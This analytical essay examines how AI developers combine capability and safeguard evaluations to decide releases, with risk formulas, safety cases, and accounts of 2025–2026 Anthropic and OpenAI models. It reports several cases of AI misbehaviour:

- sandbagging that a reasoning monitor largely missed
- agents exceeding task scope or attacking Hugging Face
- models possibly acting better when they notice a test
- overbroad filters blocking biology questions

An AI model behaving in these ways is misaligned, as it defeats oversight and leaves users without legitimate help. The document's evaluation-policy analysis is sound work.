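Anthropic allows the same kind of argument with more conditions. It promises to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even when its own contribution is small. Its risk reports come out every three to six months and assess the risk left after mitigations. The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve them, but if a comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also explicitly approve the report.

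### Four possible outcomes

Bowen and colleagues reduce the combined results to four cases, depending on whether the model has dangerous abilities without safeguards and whether the protected version refuses dangerous requests.

| | Strong refusal | Weak refusal |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous abilities found** | Probably safe to release through an API or as open weights | May be safe to release; improve the safeguards before building more capable models |
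| **Dangerous abilities found** | May be safe through a restricted API; protect the weights, and don't offer fine-tuning without highly reliable safeguards | Don't release in any form until the safeguards are stronger |

The table is most useful for the two mixed cases, in which one test alone would be misleading. A developer who looked only at refusals might publish the weights of a dangerous model because its refusals were strong, or hold back a harmless model because its refusals were weak.

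The table's main weakness is the word "refusal", because a refusal rate is a poor measure of resistance to attack. Bowen and colleagues recommend testing separately whether attackers can get around the safeguards, and they consider these tests essential for any model with dangerous abilities. A developer using the table should put the results of those tests in the columns.

The four boxes also don't show how close a model is to a boundary. A model that scores one point below the capability threshold goes in the same top row as one that can barely attempt the tasks. Only the weaker model is a sensible candidate for open weights, because better elicitation could later take the stronger one over the threshold, and nobody can recall weights once they are released.

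### A case study with 2024 models

Bowen and colleagues tried the scheme on four models: OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. All four are now old, so the results illustrate the method but are not evidence about current products.

The researchers used the released models' scores on WMDP-Chem, a set of about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, as a proxy for ability without safeguards. To measure compliance, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept only the 39 that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, marked as unsafe. An automated grader judged the answers.

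| Model | Chemistry score | Compliance with dangerous requests | If 60% is too high | If up to 80% is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% | API release may be safe with precautions | Release may be suitable |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | No release without stronger safeguards | Release may be suitable, but safeguards need work before a more capable successor |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% | May be safe even as open weights | Release may be suitable |
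| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% | May be safe even as open weights | Release may be suitable |

The last two columns use the same measurements. Raising the acceptable score from 60% to 80% changes GPT-4o from a model that nobody should release to one that OpenAI could release with some work left for later. For o1, it removes the main reason for keeping the weights secret. The choice of threshold therefore mattered as much as either test, and neither test could show where to set it. That would require finding out what chemistry score corresponds to a real ability to help make a weapon, and a multiple-choice exam is a poor way to do that.

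Sampling error also matters when a score is near a threshold. With 400 questions, the margin of error on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 55% is about five points, so its true score could be at the 60% threshold. The compliance rates are much less precise because they are based on only 39 questions. A rate of 10–15% is four to six questions, and if a model answered five, its true rate could be from about 4% to 27%. The gap between GPT-4o and the others is probably real, but 39 questions are too few to rank the other three. GPT-4o also wrote the open-ended versions, which could conceivably have made them easier for it to answer.

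Bowen and colleagues say readers shouldn't treat the numbers as definitive, and regard the chemistry scores as a lower bound on ability. The suggestion that two of the models might have been safe to release as open weights therefore needed much stronger evidence than this proxy could give.

### A worked estimate of residual risk

A developer can also combine the results into a rough number. In this illustrative example, people make 1,000 malicious attempts in a year to get a model's help with a harmful task, and safeguards stop 98% of them. Without safeguards, the model would help 70% of attempts succeed, and it keeps 80% of that ability when jailbroken.

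successful attempts = attempts × share past the safeguards × success rate without safeguards × share of ability kept

1,000 × 0.02 × 0.70 × 0.80 ≈ 11

With no safeguards, 700 attempts would have succeeded, so the safeguards prevent about 98% of the harm. If someone publishes a jailbreak that works for almost everyone, and the share of attempts that get past the safeguards rises from 2% to 90%, the same calculation gives 504 successes, even though the model and its capability score haven't changed.

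Each number has a different source.

| Number | Source |
|---|---|
| 1,000 attempts | No test; experts on the threat have to estimate it |
| 2% past the safeguards | Attacks on the production configuration |
| 70% success without safeguards | Capability evaluation of the helpful-only model |
| 80% of ability kept | Blind comparison of jailbroken answers with helpful-only answers |
| 90% after a shared jailbreak | Partly a test: testers can measure how many requests a jailbreak unlocks, but not how many attackers will get hold of it |
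| Harm from each success | No test; another expert estimate |

Monitoring after release can improve the estimate of 1,000, although it will miss anyone who evades the monitor.

The formula also leaves out how many of these people would have succeeded without the model. Of the 1,000 attempts, 20 get past the safeguards. If those 20 people would have succeeded 1% of the time on their own, the model is responsible for nearly all 11 successes. If half would have succeeded anyway, it has added only about one. An uplift trial with realistic participants can estimate that baseline success rate.

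The units have to match as well. The 2% in the example is the chance that a whole attempt gets past the safeguards, however many messages the attacker sends. If it were instead the chance per message, and each attacker sent 50 independent messages and needed only one to work, about 64% of attackers would get through. The estimate would then be 356 successes, more than 30 times the 11 a developer would report by applying the 2% to whole attempts.

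#### Which uncertainties matter

A developer can use the formula to decide where more testing would help. Suppose the 2% came from 6 successes in 300 independent attacks. The true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 4.3%, which puts the estimate between 4 and 24 successes. An error of ten points in the capability score would change the estimate by less than two successes. In this example, more attacks on the product would be a better use of time than more capability tests.

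Speed of repair matters even more once a jailbreak has spread. The figure of 504 is for a jailbreak that keeps working all year. If attempts arrive evenly, the year's total drops to about 52 if the developer fixes the jailbreak within a month, and to about 21 if the repair takes a week. Neither of the usual tests measures repair time, but a developer can rehearse a repair before release and time it.

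### When the results conflict

The formula assumes that both tests describe the same model and that each worked properly. If the results are inconsistent, the developer should find out why before multiplying them.

#### The helpful-only model scores below the ordinary one

A helpful-only model should do about as well as the ordinary model, or better, on subjects that neither version refuses. Bowen and colleagues include this in their definition. A lower score suggests that the extra training damaged the helpful-only model, that the model held back, or that it came from an earlier snapshot.

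A difference in scores between the two models could also be due to chance. Suppose both attempt 100 harmless tasks. The ordinary model solves nine that the helpful-only model misses, and the helpful-only model solves three that the ordinary model misses. The ordinary model scores six points higher, but if the two were equally able, 12 disagreements would split at least this unevenly about 15% of the time. Testers should rerun both models on new tasks, with the same tools and time limits, before they attribute the gap to training.

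If the gap remains, evaluators should read the failed transcripts and repeat the sandbagging check. They may then need a new helpful-only model, or they can use the release model with its classifiers off for any task it doesn't refuse. Until they can explain the gap, the higher score should count, because the release model has demonstrated the ability.

The same applies if a jailbroken product does better than the helpful-only model. The "share of ability kept" would then be above 100%, which usually means that the capability test failed to bring out everything the model could do. The product may have had better tools, or the attacker may have found a better way to prompt the model. Testers should rerun the capability evaluation with the attacker's tools and raise the score if necessary.

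#### The production system leaks only harmless material

Attackers sometimes get past the filters but obtain nothing useful. Suppose 40 of 1,000 attacks produce an answer that the safeguards should have blocked, but experts find that 34 of those answers contain only textbook material. The rate of serious breaches is then 0.6%, compared with 4% if the developer counted every answer.

Testers should run the blind comparison with helpful-only answers on all 40 breaches before accepting the lower figure. They should also regrade a sample of the 960 attacks graded as unsuccessful, because correcting only the breaches can lower the rate but not raise it.

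Answers that are harmless individually can also be harmful together. Testers can check for this by giving all the leaked answers to a person with the attacker's level of skill and seeing how far that person gets with a safe substitute for the dangerous task. If the answers help, the leak was serious, even though no single answer looked serious. Otherwise, the developer can record a partial breach.

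#### The two tests used different snapshots

A developer may have measured ability on a helpful-only model from March but tested the safeguards by attacking a deployed system built on a model from May. If the May model is more capable, an attacker who exploits the same gap in the filters gets better help, and multiplying the two results will give too low an estimate.

Google DeepMind partly addresses this problem by checking, after each round of post-training, whether the new version has meaningful new abilities or has materially improved. It repeats the full capability assessment if it believes the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. It may run lighter versions of its dangerous-capability tests, including automated benchmarks, to make these judgments.

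This is a sensible way to avoid expensive expert trials, but it addresses only increases in capability. A new version can also refuse less, as Gemini 3 Pro did in the persuasion tests. When the snapshot changes, testers should therefore run the automated capability tasks on the release candidate and attack the final product again. If the capability score has risen by more than the margin of error, they should also repeat the expert tests. If only a classifier has changed, the capability result is still valid and they need to repeat only the safeguard test.

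### Objections to multiplying the numbers

Many people who work on severe risks distrust calculations like the one above, and with some reason.

An average can be misleading for rare catastrophes, even when it is correct. Suppose a model's estimated number of successful attacks is 0.01 a year and one success would kill a million people. The expected number of deaths is 10,000 a year, but nobody dies in 99 years out of 100, so the record would show no deaths until the disaster. Tests can't measure such small risks directly either. With 1,000 attempts a year and the other figures unchanged, the leak rate would have to be about 1 in 56,000 to give an estimate of 0.01. Testers would need about 170,000 independent attacks with no successes to support that rate with 95% confidence.

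The calculation also treats attempts as independent, but failures tend to happen together because one published jailbreak can let everyone bypass the safeguards at once. If there is a 5% chance of such a year, with 504 successes instead of the usual 11, the average is about 36 successes a year. A developer who planned for 36 would be badly underprepared for a bad year, despite preparing for more successes than occur in most years.

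The factors in the formula can also depend on each other. People who can beat the filters may also be better than average at the harmful task. If their success rate without safeguards were 95% instead of 70%, the estimate would rise from 11 to 15.

The hardest problem is probably that nobody knows how many people will try to get past the safeguards, how skilled they are or how long they will persist. The safeguards may also affect all three, since a reputation for weak filters could attract attackers and a few well-publicised bans could deter others.

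### What a written safety case adds

A safety case sets out such estimates in a written argument, so that a reviewer can see what each one depends on and challenge the weakest. Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer can no longer use the inability argument and has to make what *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls a control safety case, which is based on measures against misuse.

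*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* shows in detail what a control case might look like for a hypothetical developer. It is about beginners with less than $30,000 who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The main claim is that the AI assistant doesn't raise the risk above a set level. Four supporting claims carry most of the weight:

- Helping beginners along one known route is the only way that the assistant could raise the risk that far.
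- The tests overstate the risk rather than understate it, including how much it could grow over the next month.
- The developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month of seeing the risk approach the limit.
- The safeguards will stay in place for as long as the product does.

The developer supports each claim with evidence. For example, to show that the tests are tough enough, it hires testers who are more skilled on average than the beginners, pays them well for success, and trains the system on their attacks only through the routine patching the product will also get.

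#### Measuring delay

The example doesn't multiply by the share of attacks that get through. It treats safeguards as a source of delay and asks how many attackers would put up with it. For any version of the assistant, the yearly risk is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts, D is the expected damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t, and f(t) describes how attackers are spread over the amounts of time they are willing to spend. The developer calculates R with the protected assistant and again with no assistant at all. The difference is the risk that the product adds.

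Safeguards enter through p(t). If an attacker makes Q requests a day to a helpful-only model, r requests take r/Q days. If getting those requests past the safeguards takes a further E(r) days, then

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_helpful-only(r/Q)

With safeguards, the attacker eventually reaches the same chance of success but takes longer. Suppose a project needs 100 requests at five a day, so it takes 20 days with a helpful-only model. If jailbreaking adds 60 days, it takes 80. If half of all would-be attackers would persist for 20 days but only one in 20 would persist for 80, the safeguards cut the number who complete the requests by 90%.

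The numbers come from the same kinds of sources as in the simpler example. Capability evaluations inform the helpful-only success curve and the pace of requests, and the safeguard evaluation supplies the delay. Experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the attackers' patience and their chance of success without AI, so the result still depends on guesses, although the example makes them explicit.

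#### How well it answers the objections

The example deals best with the shared jailbreak. Its developer simulates a deployment in which the safeguards suddenly stop working and measures how long the risk takes to pass the limit. With the example's figures, the risk passes the limit after three months, so a developer that can repair the system or restrict access within one month has time to react. The delay exists because each attack takes a long time to carry out, so beginners with a new jailbreak can't cause harm immediately.

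It also acknowledges that some of its assumptions are false, and argues that a developer can make all of them conservative. For example, it assumes that attempts are independent and that their number is fixed each year, so a new jailbreak brings in no new attackers. A developer can allow for new attackers by choosing a high number, but choosing conservative values for every input may lead it to restrict a safe product. The example itself warns that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf".

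Some of the example's evidence is out of date. Its argument that the model would behave in use as it did in testing relies partly on the view in 2025 that language models couldn't fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. There is a dispute over whether newer models act better only when they notice a test, so a developer writing a case in late 2026 would need new evidence.

The test system can also differ from the product. In the example, it patches known jailbreaks more often, which would ordinarily make the safeguards look stronger than they are. The developer addresses this by relying on an expert judgement that a beginner gains nothing from more than three successful requests a day. If that judgement is wrong, the measured delay is too long, and every estimate that uses it is wrong too.

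The method works worst for harms that need only a few requests. If one good answer is enough to cause serious damage within days, there is no long project to slow down, and a repair that takes a month comes far too late. The example leaves this problem open. A developer can't count on noticing such a failure in time, so it should probably restrict access to the ability from the start, for instance to vetted users.

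## Release decisions in 2025 and 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI more or less limited the most dangerous abilities of their strongest models to vetted users. A year earlier, OpenAI had faced the simpler question of whether to add safeguards to a product without knowing that it needed them.

### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. According to its system card, the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was OpenAI's definition of High capability. As a precaution, the company treated the agent as High and switched on the safeguards for that level.

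That was a sensible choice because proving that a model helps novices takes slow laboratory trials, and a developer that waits for the results has to delay the release or release the model without the safeguards. But outsiders can't tell from a "High" rating whether a model crossed the threshold or the developer couldn't rule that out. They could learn more about the safeguards from the tests by AISI and CAISI.

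By 2026, it was normal to classify models cautiously at the lower thresholds. Anthropic classes a model like Mythos 5 as able to help people make known weapons unless it finds compelling evidence that the model can't. It may also examine less closely whether a model meets the threshold when the safeguards are already in place, because the answer then matters less.

### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

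In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, the novel-weapons threshold, which a model crosses if it can replace scarce experts. Anthropic called this a "much less clear" judgement than for earlier models. It also said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The two statements are compatible, because a model can speed up a team of experts without being able to replace any of them. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 probably can speed up such a team and could materially raise the team's chances of success. That is a good reason to doubt whether the threshold is in the right place, because a team that is more likely to succeed is more dangerous whether or not the model has replaced anyone.

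The evidence came from two versions of the model. In the crop-disease exercise, which used the finished Mythos 5, teams took 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. In a separate trial with the earlier helpful-only version, five teams of three worked on scenarios for a biological catastrophe. They reported moderate to high help with most steps, but stress-testing revealed critical gaps in every plan.

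The most worrying result came from the finished model, but much of the reassuring evidence came from an older one. That evidence would be out of date if late training had made the model better at planning. The use of an older model probably didn't determine the outcome, because reviewers saw the same shortage of original ideas in the crop-disease exercise.

Anthropic added new safeguards even though it judged that the threshold had not been crossed. It released Fable 5 to the public with the classifiers for known weapons that all recent Claude models have, plus new ones that restrict frontier biology research. It released Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software. Anthropic was also setting up a programme to give vetted biologists access. To launch sooner, it made the new classifiers broad and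 hard to evade and left precision for later, which helps explain why users complained about blocked biology questions.

The public release also changed Anthropic's assessment of misalignment. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that it expected Fable 5 to be about as well aligned as Mythos 5, because they are the same underlying model. But because more people would rely on Fable 5, the company also had to consider the risk that a misaligned model could undermine research at other AI developers and the risk that it could undermine decisions in major governments. Neither risk had applied to Claude Mythos Preview, which had a more limited release.

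The filters on Fable 5 do not protect against theft of the weights. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of using Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards. It still rated the overall risk from novel weapons as low, partly because it saw no sign that such states were making this a priority, though it rated the risk higher than for any previous model.

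Outsiders can check only part of this. Anyone can send harmless biology questions to Fable 5 and record which ones it blocks, but outsiders cannot repeat the weapons trials without the helpful-only model, and the data for the two automated tests of novel design is unpublished. Some of the evidence came from outsiders, including a panel of biological defence specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte. The panel found Mythos 5 more capable overall than Mythos Preview, but Anthropic decided what this meant for the threshold.

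According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a third-party page that archives the system card, access to both models stopped on 12 June after a US export-control directive. If this second-hand account is right, a government order overrode the company's release decision within three days.

### The 5.1 releases

In September 2026 Anthropic again released one model with two levels of safeguards.

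| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | Identical | Identical |
| **Direct users** | The public | Vetted people and organisations |
| **Biology** | Same safeguards as Fable 5 | Looser for members of the life sciences programme |
| **Hacking** | Blocks risky dual-use work, but allows searches for flaws in source code | Looser safeguards planned for members of the cyber programme |

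Anthropic relaxes the safeguards by subject, so a biologist in the life sciences programme doesn't necessarily get the looser rules on hacking. A vetted user can make an unusually well-controlled comparison of the two products by sending both the same biology prompts, with the same tools and system prompt. The user can then attribute a consistent difference in the responses to the safeguards.

Anthropic again judged that the model fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty". It reported that it had found no critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, and that Fable 5.1 had fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. An ordinary customer can check the claim about false alarms more easily than the claim about jailbreaks.

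On Anthropic's test of automated influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range associated with the company's second tier for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because models now score near the top of the test and it uses simulated targets instead of people. Those criticisms are fair, but they apply equally to low scores, so Anthropic needs a better test before it uses a low score to clear the next model.

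### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra began with a precaution, as with ChatGPT agent. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, a conclusion it had reached the night before. On 1 September, it said it believed Astra did meet the critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

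Under OpenAI's rules, a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal.

#### The hacking evidence

OpenAI ran the published hacking tests with the access that members of Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders, would get. It says this is "not the default production configuration". Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that it had memorised some of the flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled and exploited a different one.

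The company therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws in the same JavaScript engine, all disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and found two previously unreported flaws. In separate expert-led trials, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

This evidence is much stronger than the perfect score, because the model couldn't have memorised the answers. Outsiders should be able to confirm a little of it once the engine's maintainers publish fixes for the two new flaws. They can't reproduce the rest with the model's public version, because it refuses advanced hacking requests.

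#### The biology evidence

OpenAI also rated Astra High in biology and chemistry, again as a precaution. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results of four tests of laboratory knowledge. To get an upper bound, the company also calculated each score with refusals counted as correct.

| Test | Score | Refusals counted as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
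| Errors in published protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The adjustment changes the conclusion on the third test. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and avoided another 16 by refusing or giving a deliberately incomplete answer. If it had fully attempted those 16, it could have scored anywhere from 38 to 54, and the threshold is 48. OpenAI cautiously counted three of the four tests as above the threshold, whereas treating refusals as failures would have left two.

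For the higher threshold, which concerns novel threats, OpenAI published scores for an ordinary and a helpful-only version on the same tasks, which developers rarely do.

| Test | Ordinary Astra | Helpful-only version | Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of changes to a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Cell entry by bat coronaviruses | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of a bacterial virus and its host (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

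Both versions scored well below the thresholds and scored similarly, so refusals don't explain why Astra missed them. Where the helpful-only version did worse, OpenAI used the higher score. Astra came closer on a fourth test, about assembling altered virus shells, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. The thresholds are less certain than the scores. OpenAI calls them preliminary and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

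The other weakness is sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on a quiz about dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the affected answers, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it underperformed on the biology tests. But OpenAI admits that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried. Its finding that Astra is not Critical in biology therefore depends on low scores that the model could have faked. The Critical rating in hacking doesn't have this problem, because it depends on high scores.

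OpenAI gave outsiders the versions needed to check some of this. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested an ordinary checkpoint, a helpful-only one and two configurations with safeguards. It reported 57.8% for the ordinary checkpoint on a virology test that appears to be the one in OpenAI's first row. SecureBio leaves out refused questions, whereas OpenAI counts them as wrong in one score and right in the other. Readers comparing virology scores between reports need to know how each tester counted refusals.

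#### What OpenAI released

OpenAI released Astra to the public on 3 September with the most advanced hacking help blocked. Accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk got a version that refuses more kinds of requests. A small group of testers got access for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to extend this access to Daybreak Blue members later. It expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run.

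OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card's jailbreak tests attack the model without its production classifiers, so the results measure one layer of protection. They do not prove that the public product is safe or imply that 8.5% of such attacks would work on it.

OpenAI also added a monitor that can stop an agent when it appears to be acting without authorisation. Users of ChatGPT and Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but on the API the task stops. A company that builds on the API should test how its own software handles such a stop.

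The evidence on Astra's own conduct is less settled. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack and planted tempting targets around them. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests and Astra never did. But in AISI's simulation later that month, Astra often completed attacks outside its scope. By then OpenAI had revised its system card to warn that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. AISI's result supported that warning, though it came out more than three weeks after the release.

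### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the company had shelved it after internal safety tests. The model hadn't stayed within the scope of its tasks, according to a summary in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The safeguards that made GPT-6 Astra releasable would have been much less useful here. A classifier that blocks hacking requests works when the danger comes from the user, but it doesn't help much when someone asks for ordinary work and the agent exceeds its authority to finish it. Restricting the model to vetted customers doesn't fix this either, because an agent can overstep just as easily for a trustworthy customer.

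OpenAI delayed Astra instead of relying on the monitor it had built, which is meant to catch this kind of behaviour. The delay was consistent with the company's earlier statement that monitoring can't replace good alignment. Its own experiments had also shown that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when asked to. The public has little way to check the decision, since it can't test an unreleased model.

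### Whether outside findings changed a decision

Few, if any, outside evaluations visibly changed who got access to the models in the Anthropic and OpenAI releases above. The results of METR's tests of Mythos 5 matched Anthropic's earlier conclusion about automated research.

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026, suggests that this is common. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and extracted 1,120 findings. They classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer, and 179 of those as significant risks. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

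The 86% figure measures public documentation, so it probably overstates how often companies do nothing. A developer counts as not having responded if it repairs a flaw without announcing it, or publishes the repair without crediting the tester. OpenAI's repair of the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT agent would count as a response, as would Anthropic's redesign of its classifiers after government testers found universal jailbreaks. Still, a customer who reads about a serious flaw usually cannot find out whether the developer fixed it. Companies could easily change that by publishing a response to each finding.

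Incidents have had more visible effects than evaluation reports. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) links the company's work on stronger safeguards to both that attack and the early evidence about Astra. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" in June to "low" by September because the summer's incidents had made it less certain, but it still released the 5.1 models.

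Outside testers also work under conditions that limit what they can report. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* and note that evaluators often get limited access to models, little information and little time. They add that the EU Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

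Even evaluators with generous access can face restrictions on publishing. METR (2026) received both the final GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, and could read the model's raw reasoning. In return, it signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records terms under which evaluators could publish without approval only if they ran their tests independently on the released model. Outsiders can therefore speak most freely about the configuration anyone can test, but need permission to publish what they learn from the pre-release and helpful-only versions that almost nobody else can check.

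### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with access similar to employees', and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The details below come from OpenAI's and Apollo Research's announcements, which thezvi quotes at length.

| Assessor | Question | What it may see |
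|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against OpenAI, and would its safeguards detect it? | Selected released and unreleased models, training data and records, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce misbehaviour that its tests missed? | Snapshots, records of training and tests, and monitoring records from that run |
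| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's alignment tests, and what do they leave out? | Selected released and unreleased models, the tests and their results, and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | What do the models' internal workings reveal during training? | Model internals, which its researchers analyse with their own platform |

This is much more than outside testers usually get, and it covers faults like the one that held back GPT-6.1 Astra. But it does little to test protection against misuse by customers, because the first assessments concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Other tests will still be needed to measure how hard the public product is to jailbreak.

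The engagements are also short. Apollo is sending six people for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. Transluce and OpenAI plan about eight more weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions. thezvi points out that none of the first four assessments is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He welcomes the programme but considers it well short of what Altman promised.

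Other researchers made similar complaints in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, said that Altman had overpromised and that the company wanted to "quietly walk back" his promise.

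OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The company has also linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord of September 2026. Those commitments may be easier to meet than Altman's pledge.

The restriction on conversations seems more serious than the lack of access to Slack, because employees can tell an assessor about problems that nobody wrote down. A worried employee is less likely to speak if the company has to know about the conversation first.

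Apollo's publishing terms are better. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects its conclusions. It can publish what it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders know least about.

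Anthropic made the original pledge, but in November NPR reported only that the company had said it would set up such a programme. The closest public equivalent appears to be METR's investigation of Anthropic's four hacking incidents. Because it covers past events, it is a poor substitute for an evaluator who can examine the next model before Anthropic decides whether to release it.
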